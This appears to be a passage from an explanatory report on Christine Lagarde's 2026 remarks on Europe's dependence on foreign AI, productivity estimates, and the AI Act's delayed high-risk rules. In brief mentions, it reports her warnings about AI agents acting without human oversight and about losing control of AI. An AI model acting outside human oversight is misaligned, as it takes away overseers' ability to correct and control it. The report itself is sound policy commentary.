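In Vienna on 14 September, she turned to Europe's dependence on other countries for AI. Stan (2026), in *Lagarde: Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off*, reports her figures that the United States produced 59 notable AI models the previous year, China 35, and France and the UK one each. The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. Lagarde warned that AI would soon screen goods at borders and clear bank payments, so a foreign power could hit every sector at once by withdrawing access. According to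 Reuters' *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns* (2026), she called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe".

Lagarde wanted more European data centres, running models "good enough" for most tasks. Ecker (2026), in *Lagarde in Wien*, reports that she made financing AI the top priority. A government that cuts off access to a model can do damage within the hour. European data centres would still need foreign chips, but a halt in chip sales would do damage slowly because installed chips would keep working.

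Estimates of how much AI could raise productivity vary widely. In Vienna, Lagarde said that rapid adoption could raise it by up to 4% over a decade, or about 0.4% a year. In Bratislava she had mentioned 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which would compound to between 8% and 14% over a decade. The loss from any rule that slows adoption is therefore equally uncertain. On the Vienna figure, a year's delay would leave productivity at most about 0.4% lower, a large economic loss but one that might be worth accepting to avoid a serious accident.

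### Safeguards and faster adoption

Most of the barriers to AI adoption that Lagarde wants removed have little to do with AI safety. Cheaper electricity and a single capital market would speed up adoption without weakening any protection against dangerous AI. Anadolu Ajansı reported that on 1 October 2026 she called the AI Act an important step that sets rules according to risk. That view is consistent with her call the same day for Europe to develop its own AI so as not to depend on a switch "controlled elsewhere", which Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : Lagarde appelle l’Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques* (2026) reported.

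Fast adoption does conflict with data protection, though. In Vienna, Lagarde described an "awkward choice", according to a *Guardian* report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha. Europe could adopt AI slowly because it cannot protect its data, and give up growth, or adopt it fast and depend on others. She proposed hosting the models in Europe, which would ease the conflict without weakening privacy law.

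The conflict is harder to avoid for high-risk uses. A bank that wants AI to decide on loans is the kind of adopter Lagarde is encouraging, but the Act requires it to keep records and provide human oversight. Those duties take time and money, but they also protect applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, and a bank may be more willing to buy a system that its developer has had to document.

Legislators have dealt with this for now by delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the delay is meant to allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins. The ECB had made a similar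 request for credit scoring in 2021. The law also prohibits new categories of AI and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The risk-based approach remains, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy resisted in 2023, have applied since August 2025. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement role would begin on schedule in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, which all three countries accepted as the core of the Act, will apply later, more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

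### The "former AI sceptic"

Central Banking's description of Lagarde as "a former AI sceptic", in its report on Bratislava, does not fit her record, whether "sceptic" means someone who doubts that AI will amount to much or someone who worries about its dangers. The 2023 evidence does not show such doubt, because she called AI a revolution in both New York and Jackson Hole. She also continued to warn about its dangers. *‘Unpredictable’ risk driven by AI, geopolitics*, also from Central Banking, reports that she told a conference in September 2024 that AI creates new vulnerabilities, and Anadolu Ajansı reported that on 1 October 2026 she warned about AI agents that act without human oversight.

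The best argument for the label is the difference in what she said about speed. In New York she passed on the experts' advice not to go too fast, but in Bratislava she warned Europe against going too slowly. One person could hold both views, because the experts were mainly worried about laboratories building more powerful systems, while her Bratislava warning was about businesses using existing ones. Still, she did not mention losing control of AI in Bratislava, though she had raised it before.

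In April 2025 she gave one reason for the new emphasis, saying that Europe could no longer be sure of "frictionless access" to technology developed overseas. That had seemed a much smaller problem in 2023. Her concern about losing access resembles what she told the students in Florence, since in both cases she worried that Europeans would lose control over decisions that affect them.
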